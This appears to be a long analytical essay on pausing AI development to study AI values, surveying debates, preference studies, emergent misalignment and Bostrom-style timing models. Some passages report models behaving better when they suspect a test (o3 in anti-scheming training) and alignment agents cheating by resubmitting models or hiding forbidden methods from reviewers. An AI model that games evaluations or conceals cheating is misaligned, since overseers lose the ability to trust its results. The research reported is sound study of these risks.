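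The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, who helped found effective altruism, have taken the idea of keeping options open much further. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe from existential catastrophe, then spend a long time working out what kind of future would be best before doing anything irreversible on a large scale. MacAskill defends a similar period in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). They call it the long reflection, and MacAskill has suggested it might last a million years.

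A six-month pause could help make a long reflection possible by preventing a premature handover, and AIs could take part in that reflection too. Replying to Barnett, Ozzie Gooen suggested that humans and AIs could both focus on understanding consciousness and wellbeing much better, and then reconsider what to do with the universe. He said he would be nervous about this if it involved intense suffering or highly immoral treatment of AIs in the meantime. People who hope for an AI-directed future can accept such a plan as long as it leaves a real chance of a handover at the end.

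### How precisely values have to be right

The example has only two kinds of AI, and both produce a future in the same broad range of value as the human one. Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) that possible futures differ in value much more than this. They think a future could be peaceful, rich and free and still achieve only a small fraction of its possible value, because most of that value depends on getting values quite precisely right.

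One of their reasons is that a future can go wrong in many independent ways. A civilisation might be wrong about which beings matter, what makes a life good, or how to use the resources of other star systems. If the value of the whole is the product of several such factors, modest failures on each can together remove most of it. A civilisation that gets halfway to the best result on each of six factors ends up with one sixty-fourth of the possible value, or less than 2 per cent.

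On this view, neither human control nor a handover to whatever AI companies happen to build is likely to produce a future close to the best one. Both camps should then care less about which of the two is better and more about how to improve either. If the best future is worth 5,000 units and the two defaults are worth about 100 each, research that raises the chance of reaching the best future by one percentage point adds about 49 units. That is more than anyone could gain from a perfect study in the earlier example.

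The claim is more plausible on some moral views than others. A utilitarian who thinks that value grows in proportion to the resources devoted to the best possible experiences will count very few outcomes as close to ideal, since a slightly wrong idea of the best experience could waste most of the universe. Someone who thinks that a flourishing, just society achieves most of what matters will count many more. Moorhouse and MacAskill recognise that some views are easier to satisfy than others.

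Even if values that are nearly right are worth little, that alone doesn't justify a pause. It makes getting them exactly right more valuable but also harder, and a few months of research might barely change the odds. It also makes human reflection less reassuring, because people who keep control and think carefully may still get them slightly wrong.

### Barnett's reply

Barnett gave Gloor several reasons for still opposing a pause. They challenge different assumptions in the argument, and some matter more to AI enthusiasts than to sceptics.

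He first argued that more time doesn't ensure that anyone will make AIs better by an impartial standard, and that research on aligning AI with human interests could equally well entrench particular biases, protect existing social structures or limit moral diversity. This challenges the assumption that a pause would produce a reliable study of the right subject. A study no better than a coin toss is worth nothing, and it does harm if people trust it. If they followed such a study, the enthusiast would expect 105.5 instead of 111, and the sceptic would expect 86 instead of 100.

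Barnett later made the doubt more general. In May 2025, he said that possible futures may differ enormously in value, but people forecast them so badly that the differences should carry little weight in almost all ordinary decisions. He compared this with being kind to the people around him. An elaborate argument might show that rudeness has better effects in the very long run, but he couldn't evaluate it reliably, so he keeps to the direct benefits of kindness. Greenblatt, who was arguing with him, did not find this approach convincing for high-stakes decisions.

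Barnett is right that advocates of a pause need to explain how people would use it. But advocates of full-speed development have the same problem, because companies racing to sell products have no particular reason to choose training methods that produce impartial morals. Barnett thinks the default pace may allow more diversity and freedom in how people shape AI systems. That is possible, but a handful of companies copying each other's methods might not provide much diversity. His doubts about forecasting also apply less strongly to some of the traits on Gloor's list, since finding out whether an AI keeps its agreements doesn't require predicting the next million years.

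His worry about entrenchment concerns a different assumption, that people who keep control will give it up if the evidence favours doing so. Suppose a perfect study finds that AI values are good, but the people in charge would then hand over control only half the time. The enthusiast's expected value from waiting falls from 135 to 117.5. If they would hand over control only a quarter of the time, it falls to under 109, and the enthusiast would do better to hand over control immediately and get 111. The sceptic never loses in this way, having planned to keep control anyway. Entrenchment is therefore mainly a reason for people who already favour AI to oppose a pause, and a credible promise to act on favourable results would partly answer it.

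Barnett also expects a pause to require coercion, surveillance and social control, especially once AI is an integral part of the economy. He thinks the controls would be far more burdensome than those on nuclear weapons, and would expand state power and restrict competition. Belrose raised a similar concern in the 2023 debate, arguing that enforcing a global pause would unacceptably increase the risk of permanent worldwide tyranny. Barnett wrote at the time that there was a 10 to 50 per cent chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years.

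The value-of-information example leaves this out, because it assumes that the human-directed future is still worth 100 after the pause. If the controls outlast the study and reduce that future to 80, the sceptic who relies on the 80 per cent study expects about 95 from pausing, less than the 100 available without it. The enthusiast still gains from pausing, expecting almost 116 rather than 111. Sceptics about AI therefore have more reason to worry about heavy-handed enforcement, since they are more likely to end up in the human-directed future it damages. A mild and temporary pause would avoid most of this loss, but might be easier to evade.

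Finally, Barnett pointed out that a delay would harm existing people, perhaps causing around a billion premature deaths if it held back medicine by a decade. The size of this harm depends on what AI could do for medicine and how soon. His objection also raises a problem with measuring everything in one set of units, because the gains in the example are mostly for beings who don't exist yet. On a person-affecting view, those gains count for little or nothing, so studying AI values is worth a delay only if it protects or benefits people who are alive now. Gloor's suggestion of making AIs nice to humans then becomes the main reason for the study.

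Barnett conceded that spending a short period on improving how developers build AIs might bring some benefits, if someone could guarantee its length and it had no other drawbacks. So he objects to the conditions under which governments would probably carry out a pause, not to the argument in principle. He would rather offer AIs legal rights and a peaceful way to join society, and constrain anyone, human or AI, who threatens violence.

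### When free information does harm

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved the theorem behind the value-of-information calculation: free information never makes a rational decision-maker expect to do worse. They can always ignore the information and do what they would have done without it, so they expect to do at least as well with it, and better if some result would change their choice.

The theorem applies to one person whose aims stay the same and who draws correct conclusions from the evidence. A pause would involve many companies and governments with different aims, and each would react to what the others had learned. With more than one decision-maker, free information can leave all of them worse off. The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed this in 1971, using insurance as an example. People who don't know whose house will burn down can agree to share the loss. If everyone learns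 in advance whose house it will be, the others have no reason to insure it, and everyone loses that protection.

Something similar could happen with AI values. Imagine two groups that want different futures and don't know which of them advanced AI systems would favour. If they compromise, each gets 50 units. If they fight, the favoured group gets 70 and the other gets 10. While neither knows which group is favoured, each expects only 40 from fighting, so both prefer to compromise. Now suppose a free and perfectly accurate study reveals the answer to everyone. The favoured group then refuses to compromise, because it can get 70 by fighting. The study therefore lowers each group's expected value from 50 to 40 before anyone sees the result.

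A further problem is that findings about how to make an AI fair and cooperative may also help someone make it loyal to themselves. A government could use the research to build a more obedient army, and its rivals might respond by cutting their own safety work short. Gloor's lie detectors could help a dictator find dissidents as well as help AIs keep the peace.

People's aims can also change during a pause. Officials who run temporary controls may come to value the controls for their own sake. The public might grow attached to AIs that companies have designed to win sympathy, as Christiano feared. In either case, whoever receives the results may use them for purposes that those who agreed to the pause would reject.

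Studying AI values can still be worthwhile, but these problems affect how to organise a pause. In the example with two groups, a binding agreement signed before the study would preserve the compromise. Agreeing beforehand on what evidence would justify a handover, and who would have a say in it, would also answer part of Barnett's worry about entrenchment. Without such an agreement, the gain to humanity in the simple calculation may not exist, because humanity as a whole does not make the decision.

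### What the AIs themselves might suffer

Anyone who takes AI values as seriously as Barnett does should also care about how people treat AI systems. The philosophers Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that treating these systems ethically is much harder to reconcile with aligning them than it seems. To align an AI, developers may confine it, watch everything it does and modify its goals. If the AI has interests, such treatment could wrong it deeply. The wrongs they discuss include destroying AI systems, systematically deceiving them and making them suffer.

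Bradley and Saad illustrate the argument with Emma, an imaginary computer emulation of a human brain, which a company builds from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Emma starts as an incoherent average of their minds. After the equivalent of several million years of biological processing, she plausibly has experiences, but in fragments, like someone dreaming or suffering from psychosis. She thinks coherently only after about another million years of trial and error, and safety rules then require the company to test her in a secure virtual environment. Bradley and Saad start with an emulation partly because it is easier to judge her treatment fairly when nobody yet profits from one. They then ask whether the same concerns apply to advanced successors of today's language models.

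Bradley and Saad hold that a system merits moral consideration if the evidence gives a non-negligible probability that it has moral interests in its own right. They see a strong presumption against creating and aligning such systems, and conclude that developers should delay them "unless and until such ethical issues are resolved". They don't claim that developers cannot align such systems ethically, or even that they probably won't.

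The delay would apply only to systems that merit moral consideration, so research on simpler systems could continue. But because the bar for moral consideration is low, the delay could cover many of the most advanced systems that companies hope to build. It also has no fixed end date, which is what Barnett fears in a pause. Still, he shares the concern behind it, since he opposes treating AIs merely as property to be controlled.

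Their argument gives people who welcome AI successors another reason to want time for study before deployment. Companies can copy a finished system cheaply and sell its labour at scale, so once a profitable system exists they will have a strong incentive to discount its interests, and any mistreatment could spread very quickly. But the argument also complicates Gloor's proposal. Researchers who want to know what an AI values may have to deceive it, confine it or alter it to see how it reacts. If the AI can suffer, the study harms it, and people who give its welfare full weight have to count that harm against the study.

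Emma's story even includes a long pause. After AI systems cause a series of catastrophes in the late 2030s, governments ban models more advanced than the leading one of 2030. The ban is still in force in 2080, but it doesn't cover brain emulation, so the company that builds Emma complies with it. Employees who raise ethical concerns tend to leave quietly for other jobs. People have had a little over forty years to work out how to treat a mind like hers, but they have mostly spent that time finding new uses for the models they already had.

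## What research on AI values can find out, and how fast

Gloor's case for a pause depends on people being able to learn something useful about AI values before it ends. Researchers can already describe how models rank outcomes, which tasks they avoid and how a little bad training changes their behaviour. It is much harder to find out what a model would do with real power, which is what anyone considering a handover most needs to know.

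### Asking a model to choose

The simplest method is to offer a language model two outcomes and ask which it prefers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this with 23 models and 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked each question with the options in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome, since a model may not always give the same answer.

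The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which each outcome's utility has a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is Φ((μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If x's mean utility is one unit higher than y's, and each has a variance of 0.5, the AI should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. When the formula fits well, a single ranking of outcomes explains most of the AI's choices.

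The fit improved as models became larger. The largest gave circular preferences (A over B, B over C, but C over A) in less than 1 per cent of random triples. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, they named their top-ranked option more than 60 per cent of the time. Some rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

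The result about human lives depended on the questionnaire. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had GPT-4o compare the same eleven countries on a four-point scale, which forced it to favour one country in each comparison, and again got an unequal ranking. On a five-point scale with a neutral option, it chose "no preference" every time. They also gave five models an opinion survey and changed details that should not matter, such as whether the answer options began or ended with "very important". These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between real countries.

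The forced choices and the neutral answer could both be artefacts. A model may give the neutral answer because it learned in training that the proper reply is to value all lives equally. Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny favouring any country if asked outright. Neither questionnaire settles what the model would do if it had to send out real ambulances.

### Watching what a model does

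Economists often prefer to infer what people want from choices that have consequences. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, applied this idea to 20 models from ten developers by making them carry out whichever task they picked. Models were more likely to choose the shorter version of a task when the work was tedious, such as alphabetizing words, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. This tendency was stronger in more capable models. All 20 also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. With other features held constant, the effect was roughly equivalent to choosing the more comfortable question 86 per cent of the time.

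Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, because a model that no longer flatters its users may still avoid giving them bad news. This sort of trait belongs on Gloor's list, since AIs and humans who share a world will need reliable information. The dislike of tedium matters less, but companies probably didn't intend it, because they want to sell models that do boring work. Wang and colleagues couldn't trace its origin because they had no access to the models from before developers turned them into assistants.

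A preference may also have little influence outside the experiment that revealed it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026), seven models first ranked outcomes such as saving lives in various countries, and the fitted rankings predicted 94 per cent of further choices. The models then entered a writing competition. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Blind judges preferred the entries written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, about what chance would give.

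The judges could recognise better work, since a model's entry won 77 per cent of the time when the prompt simply urged it to try hard. Entries got worse when winning would fund something generally harmful, and won only about 40 per cent of comparisons with entries that had no cause attached. Zhou and Ackerman had picked causes that developers had probably trained models to reject. Values that developers train for directly may therefore influence behaviour more than preferences that models pick up by accident, although writing quality is only one kind of behaviour.

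*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports a more hopeful result. Preferences inferred from a model's choices under uncertainty describe its later actions much better than the preferences it states. Even so, a consistent ranking of outcomes is weak evidence that an AI will pursue what it ranks highest. This is a reason to worry less about GPT-4o's alarming exchange rates, but also to take less comfort from Mazeika and colleagues' finding that larger models tend to dislike coercive power.

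### Values in ordinary conversations

Researchers can also study what models do in real use. For *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) started with 700,000 conversations with Anthropic's model Claude from one week in February 2025. They kept the 308,210 that called for judgement rather than mainly facts, and used Claude to label the values in each so that no human had to read private messages.

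The researchers found 3,307 distinct values in Claude's conversations, from filial piety to national security. The most common were helpfulness and professionalism, which each appeared in about 23 per cent of the conversations. Claude usually went along with its users' values. It strongly resisted them in 3 per cent of cases, typically when someone wanted harmful or unethical material. Claude expressed values such as dominance and amorality in a very small number of conversations, which helped the researchers find possible jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training.

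These conversations are more realistic than a questionnaire, but they show Claude in only one job, so they tell us little about how it would act in a role with far more power. The method also needs many real users, so a developer can't use it to vet a model before release. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may be inclined to see helpfulness in its own answers.

### How narrow training changes a model's character

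In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write computer code with security holes. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small, specialised set of examples. Unexpectedly, the models also behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. Most of this broader misbehaviour disappeared when the examples presented the same code as material for a security course. The effect apparently depended on what the examples implied about the writer's intentions as well as on the code.

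Greenblatt worried that training might leave AIs with slightly broken aims, and this is one concrete way that could happen. Later studies disagree about the mechanism but have made the effect more predictable. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports experiments on the activations of one fairly small model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Activations are the numbers that pass from layer to layer as the model processes text. A few directions in these activations, already present before fine-tuning, seemed to carry the bad character. Blocking those directions throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding them to a model that had never received the bad training raised the rate to as much as 45.4 per cent.

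Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, doubt that the model takes on a new persona. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how close 822 test prompts were to the bad training data in the model's internal representations. After fine-tuning, the closer prompts tended to get worse answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and the "evilness" of the answers across twelve combinations of models and datasets. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that a model's activations before narrow training could predict its scores afterward.

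Presenting the same content in a different format, for instance by turning bad medical advice into code, cut misalignment by about half on average. Li and colleagues also tried to repair a model that had learned bad medical advice by removing a direction they had found in a model that had learned insecure code, but the medical-advice model got worse.

The two accounts may be compatible. The persona experiments used fine-tuned models that other researchers had already published. Li and colleagues found that models trained on those researchers' various kinds of bad advice do share a direction, except for models trained on data in the form of code.

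Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, asked how far bad behaviour spreads from one subject to another. They trained five models on unsafe medical or sports advice, using many different settings, then measured the rate of unsafe answers on the training subject, p(in), and on a new subject, p(out). For each pair of subjects, the rates followed roughly the same line in all five models:

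Φ⁻¹(p(out)) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p(in))

Φ⁻¹ turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve, and β measures how strongly the behaviour spreads. If α were −0.5 and β were 0.6, a model that gave unsafe medical answers 84 per cent of the time would give unsafe home-repair answers roughly 54 per cent of the time.

Mukherjee and colleagues found that most of the usual training settings affected how thoroughly a model learned the bad behaviour, but not how far it spread at a given level of learning. Training only the model's last three layers did reduce the spread. A developer might use this to teach one narrow behaviour with fewer side effects. It didn't help with sycophancy, which spread almost completely whichever layers the researchers trained.

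### Reading values from the inside

If a model's activations encode its values, researchers might be able to measure them there instead of trusting its answers. Mazeika and colleagues trained probes, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from activations, to predict the utility a model assigns to each outcome. In larger models, the probes' estimates explained the model's choices nearly as well as utilities fitted directly to those choices. But a probe shows only that the information is present, and the model might not use it.

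Changing a model's activations is a stronger test. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes an attempt to repair Llama-3.3-70B after fine-tuning on risky financial data had raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent. The repair pushed the fine-tuned model's activations in a direction that represented honesty in the original model. This raised the fine-tuned model's score on an honesty test from 46 per cent to between 75 and 79 per cent, depending on the technique, compared with 56 per cent for the original model. It still gave misaligned answers more than a fifth of the time.

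A model can evidently become more honest than it has ever been and still remain harmful in other ways. Researchers trying to identify a model's values therefore have to look for each trait separately, and they can look only for traits they have thought of. None of these techniques produces a full list of a model's values.

### Models that recognise a test

An AI that wants power has a reason to behave well until it has power. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published a study of training meant to stop models from scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims their developers don't share. In their tests, the training cut the rate of covert misbehaviour by OpenAI's model o3 from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. The models covertly misbehaved less often when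 the researchers altered this reasoning to make them aware of a test, and more often when the changes made them unaware of it. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from models getting better at spotting tests.

Wang and colleagues think this is less of a problem for their experiments, because models faced the consequences of their choices and couldn't easily guess a "right" answer. Their argument is convincing for alphabetical lists, but almost any model could guess the right answer to a question about seizing power.

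Passing a test is weaker evidence about an AI's values than failing one, because a treacherous AI can often recognise the test and behave well. Suppose a trustworthy AI passes 95 per cent of the time and a treacherous one passes 90 per cent of the time. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely would be only about 51 per cent confident that the AI was trustworthy if it passed, but about 67 per cent confident that it was treacherous if it failed.

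Doubts about test results matter most to people who hope to hand over control to AI, because they need good results they can believe. They also need to know how an AI would behave once nobody could correct it. Researchers can't test that directly without giving the AI real power, and a capable AI may recognise a simulation. Studying a model's activations might help if they reveal plans that differ from its public behaviour, but researchers would first have to check that the signs they rely on don't change when the model suspects a test.

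### How much AI labour could speed things up

The work might go much faster if AI systems did it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known faults in small models, including deception, sycophancy and power seeking. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, write up a training method, try it for about half an hour on a single chip and post the result for the others to build on.

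Three to five benchmarks, or standard tests, measured each fault. A method's score on a benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed, so raising a model from 60 to 80 per cent scored one half. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these scores, which is zero if any score is zero, so an agent couldn't win by fixing one benchmark and neglecting another. Methods that clearly damaged a model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions did not count.

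For all ten faults, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years of experience. Each researcher had up to eight hours to propose a method, and their 30 ideas covered seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 an hour for each researcher. Starting from a human idea made no difference to how well an agent did.

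The contest was rather uneven because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so owed something to luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat the contest as a direct comparison. They also point out that researchers at leading companies might do better with more time and stronger incentives.

In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the Opus model scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten faults. The version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training scored 72 per cent. But the unfinished model had already had some training with alignment in mind before Sonnet began, and the audit covered only these ten faults.

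Monitors caught the agents cheating in 2.4 per cent of attempts in the main experiments. Usually an agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance, but a few tried to hide forbidden methods from the reviewer. Chen and colleagues warn that an AI more intent on high scores could hide its cheating better.

These results are encouraging evidence that a short pause could improve AI character. But the agents worked on faults that people had already identified and built tests for, and the experiments were very quick. An agent can run 50 half-hour experiments one after another, learning from each, in about a day. If a fault shows up only after a model has worked on something for three days, the same series takes five months. More computers would shorten that only if some of the experiments didn't depend on earlier results and could run at the same time.

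### What takes longer

Some alignment research has no clear measure of success. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AIs doing this research could make systematic errors that neither people nor other AIs notice. Their work would look convincing, and developers would wrongly believe the next system was safe. This could happen even if none of the AIs was trying to sabotage the research.

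In moral philosophy, an AI can quickly produce arguments about good successors and check whether their conclusions follow, but nobody has a benchmark for whether the premises are true. If people let an AI decide which values are good, they rely on the same AI values they set out to examine. They can judge its arguments themselves, but then the research can go only as fast as they read and think.

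AI labour could speed up some research on consciousness by helping to analyse brain recordings and work out what each theory implies for a given system, but studies of living people and animals would still take time.

Public deliberation may be the hardest to speed up. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly, a group picked by lot to discuss a public question. The training reduced the model's political bias, and the change carried over to new questions. But the researchers simulated the assembly, generating its members' profiles from US census data.

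There is good reason to doubt such substitutes. Khan and colleagues prompted models to answer a survey as people from 15 countries would. Even with prompts optimised for the purpose, the models' answers differed from real people's answers almost twice as much as answers from people in different countries differed from each other. Better models may imitate people more accurately, but an imitation can't consent to anything on a citizen's behalf.

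The steps that AI doesn't speed up limit how much time it can save. Suppose a decision about AI successors needs a year of experiments followed by a year of public deliberation. If AI labour makes the experiments ten times faster, the total falls from 24 months to about 13. Making them a hundred times faster would save only about one more month.

### Whether the results would hold for later models

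During a pause, researchers would study existing models, but most of the value at stake depends on later models, which developers may train differently. Several of these studies tested how well a finding holds when something changes.

| Finding | What changed | Did it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods reduce known faults (Chen and colleagues) | Models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large | Yes, for the selected methods |
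| Bad behaviour spreads between subjects along a shared line (Mukherjee and colleagues) | Models left out when fitting the line | Well for sycophancy (typical R² of 0.94), less well for unsafe advice (0.67) |
| Misaligned models share an internal direction (Li and colleagues) | Training data in a different format | Often not |
| More capable models have more consistent preferences (Mazeika and colleagues) | Real tasks instead of imagined outcomes, tested by Wang and colleagues | Yes for answering questions, unclear for professional work |

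An R² of 0.67 means the line leaves about a third of the variation in a new model's behaviour unexplained. The averages also hide some large errors. When the five models were trained on unsafe sports advice and tested on medical questions, the slope was between 0.39 and 0.66 for four of them but only 0.16 for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. A forecast based on the other four would have greatly overestimated how much the behaviour spread as OLMo learned it.

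These changes are also small compared with the gap between the models researchers can study now and an AI able to run the world. Sonnet 5 and the unfinished Opus 4.8 scored 156 and 158 on a common index of capability. Wang and colleagues found that, on professional tasks, strong models tended to have preferences similar to those of other strong models, and weak models to those of other weak ones. Preferences may therefore change as models improve, though differences in training could also explain the pattern.

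Changes in training could matter as much as changes in capability. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' values become more similar as the models get larger, and suspect this is because they learn from much of the same text. The similarity might not last if developers rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether their improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning.

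Findings about the preferences of one particular model will probably go out of date soonest. GPT-4o's opinion of various countries is weak evidence about a system built several years later. Lessons about method, such as offering the model a neutral answer and checking whether a preference affects behaviour, should last longer. The discovery that narrow training can change a model's whole character should also last longer, since it gives developers a reason to check for the same thing in any system they train in a similar way.

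A reliable rule connecting training to behaviour would be more useful than any of these, because developers could use it to predict a model's character before building it. Chen and colleagues suggest developing such forecasts from past models, by using what researchers knew about one generation to predict the faults of the next. A complete halt to training would make the forecasts hard to test, because researchers would have to try them on old models whose faults they already know.

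## What waiting costs, and how long a wait is worth it

During a pause for research, people die whom advanced AI might have saved. How long a pause is justified despite those deaths depends mostly on how fast the research lowers the risk and on whether people not yet born count as well as those alive now.

### Deaths during a pause

In 2025, Barnett estimated how many deaths a pause could cause. About 63 million people die each year, and the figure should reach about 74 million by 2035. He assumed that 68 million people would die in a typical year and that advanced AI could have saved all of them. On these assumptions, a ten-year pause would cause 680 million deaths, or 8.3 per cent of the world's population. That is more than the combined death toll of the two world wars, the Mongol conquests and three of the deadliest wars in Chinese history.

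He supposed that the pause would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. Someone alive today would then avoid a 1 per cent chance of dying in a catastrophe but face an average 8.3 per cent chance of dying during the pause. Even a two-year pause with the same benefit would fail the test, since about 1.7 per cent of people would die in that time.

Barnett based the 2 per cent on an old post by the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda, who had written that a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe was enough to justify working on AI risk. Nanda replied that he had meant this as a lower bound that almost anyone could accept, and that his own estimate was higher. He agreed that a pause is bad on utilitarian grounds if future people count for nothing and the pause lowers the risk by less than about one percentage point a year. He expected a pause to lower the risk by notably more than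 that, but admitted this was a more controversial belief. He also thought a true pause was nearly impossible, and hoped for policies that would slow the dangerous work while letting medical research continue.

The two therefore roughly agree on how much a pause has to lower the risk to justify each year it lasts. If 68 million people are 0.83 per cent of the population, the reduction has to be at least 0.83 percentage points a year. In Barnett's example, it is only a tenth of a percentage point a year.

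That exchange rate relies on generous assumptions about medicine, which both men accepted for the sake of argument. Advanced AI would have to save everyone who now dies, including accident victims. If it saved half of them, a pause would need to cut the risk by only about 0.4 points a year. The rate also depends on whether specialised medical AI could keep improving during the pause. A lag between building AGI and curing diseases matters less than it might seem, because a one-year pause delays the cures by a year however long the lag is.

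Barnett also counts every death as an equal loss, which makes sense only if AI greatly extends life. If AI cured diseases without slowing ageing, an 80-year-old who survived cancer might gain ten years, while a catastrophe would take about forty years from the average person. Each death during the pause would then count about a quarter as much, and the break-even point would fall to about 0.2 points a year.

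### Launch now or never

Bostrom works through this trade-off in much more detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counting only people alive today. He prefers to compare building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette because someone who refuses to play is safe.

His simplest model has two options, which are to launch superintelligence immediately or never launch it. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. People would then live for 1,400 years on average.

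If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any x below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the limit would be 33 per cent. It would rise to 67 per cent if those 60 years were twice as good as life is now.

Bostrom told one reader that the model shows only that taking a 97 per cent risk would raise life expectancy under its assumptions, not that the risk is acceptable. The model also leaves out the most obvious alternative, which is to wait until the launch is safer.

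### How long to wait

The next model lets people choose when to launch. It uses these symbols:

- m₀ is the yearly risk of dying before superintelligence, set at 1/40, or 2.5 per cent;
- m₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch, set at 1/1,400;
- p₀ is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone;
- r is the rate at which safety research lowers that chance, so that after t years it is p = p₀e^(−rt).

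If research removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year, r is −ln(1 − g). A yearly reduction of 10 per cent gives an r of about 0.105. Expected remaining life with a launch after t years is:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t)(1 − p)/m₁

The first term is the life people can expect before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow. To find the best date, set the derivative to zero and divide out the common factor:

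m₁ − m₀(1 − p) + rp = 0, so p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

Substituting p₀e^(−rt) for p and solving for t gives the formula in the paper:

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the result is negative, the best policy is to launch at once. In the middle line, rp is the risk that another year of waiting removes, and m₀(1 − p) is the loss from people who die in that year but would otherwise have lived to enjoy a successful launch. The small m₁ is there because people still live through the year they spend waiting. The best time to launch is when the gains and losses are equal, which happens at the same level of risk whatever the starting risk was.

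If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, that level is 0.0243/0.130, or about 19 per cent. The risk takes 9.4 years to fall that far from 50 per cent, and about 8 months from 20 per cent.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 80% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
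| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best wait is short when safety progress is either very fast or very slow. Fast progress makes it worth waiting until the risk is very low, which takes only a year or two. When progress is slow, a year of waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime. The best wait is longest when progress falls between these extremes, or when the risk is so high that even slow progress justifies waiting. If a launch today were 99 per cent likely to kill everyone and research removed 1 per cent of the risk each year, the best wait would be 35.5 years. If research removed none of that risk, the best choice under the model would be never to launch.

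In the example with a 50 per cent risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, launching immediately gives a life expectancy of 700 years, and waiting 9.4 years raises it to about 910. Waiting is therefore better by the model's measure, even though about a fifth of the people alive today die during the wait and the launch still has a 19 per cent chance of killing everyone else.

Bostrom's model exaggerates the first of those losses. A constant 2.5 per cent yearly risk of death gives the right average lifespan, but most deaths come late in life, and by Barnett's count only about 0.83 per cent of the population dies each year. Using that figure, the wait grows from 9.4 years to about 19 when the risk from AI starts at 50 per cent, and from 8 months to about 10 years when it starts at 20 per cent. The true waits would be somewhat shorter, because today's population will die faster as it ages, but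 Bostrom's simplification still makes waiting look considerably worse than it is.

Assuming a lifespan longer than 1,400 years, a figure some readers called arbitrary, would make almost no difference. If superintelligence let people live for millions of years, as those readers said it might, the best wait in the main example would fall only from 9.4 years to 9.1. A smaller gain would matter much more. If a successful launch raised life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the best wait would be over 19 years, because there would be less reason to hurry.

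### Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion

Life expectancy is a crude measure of what people want. Bostrom adds three refinements, one on top of another. With a 10 per cent yearly reduction in risk, the best waits change as follows:

| What the model counts | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Years of life | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| With future years discounted at 3% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
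| With life after superintelligence also twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
| With risk aversion as well | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

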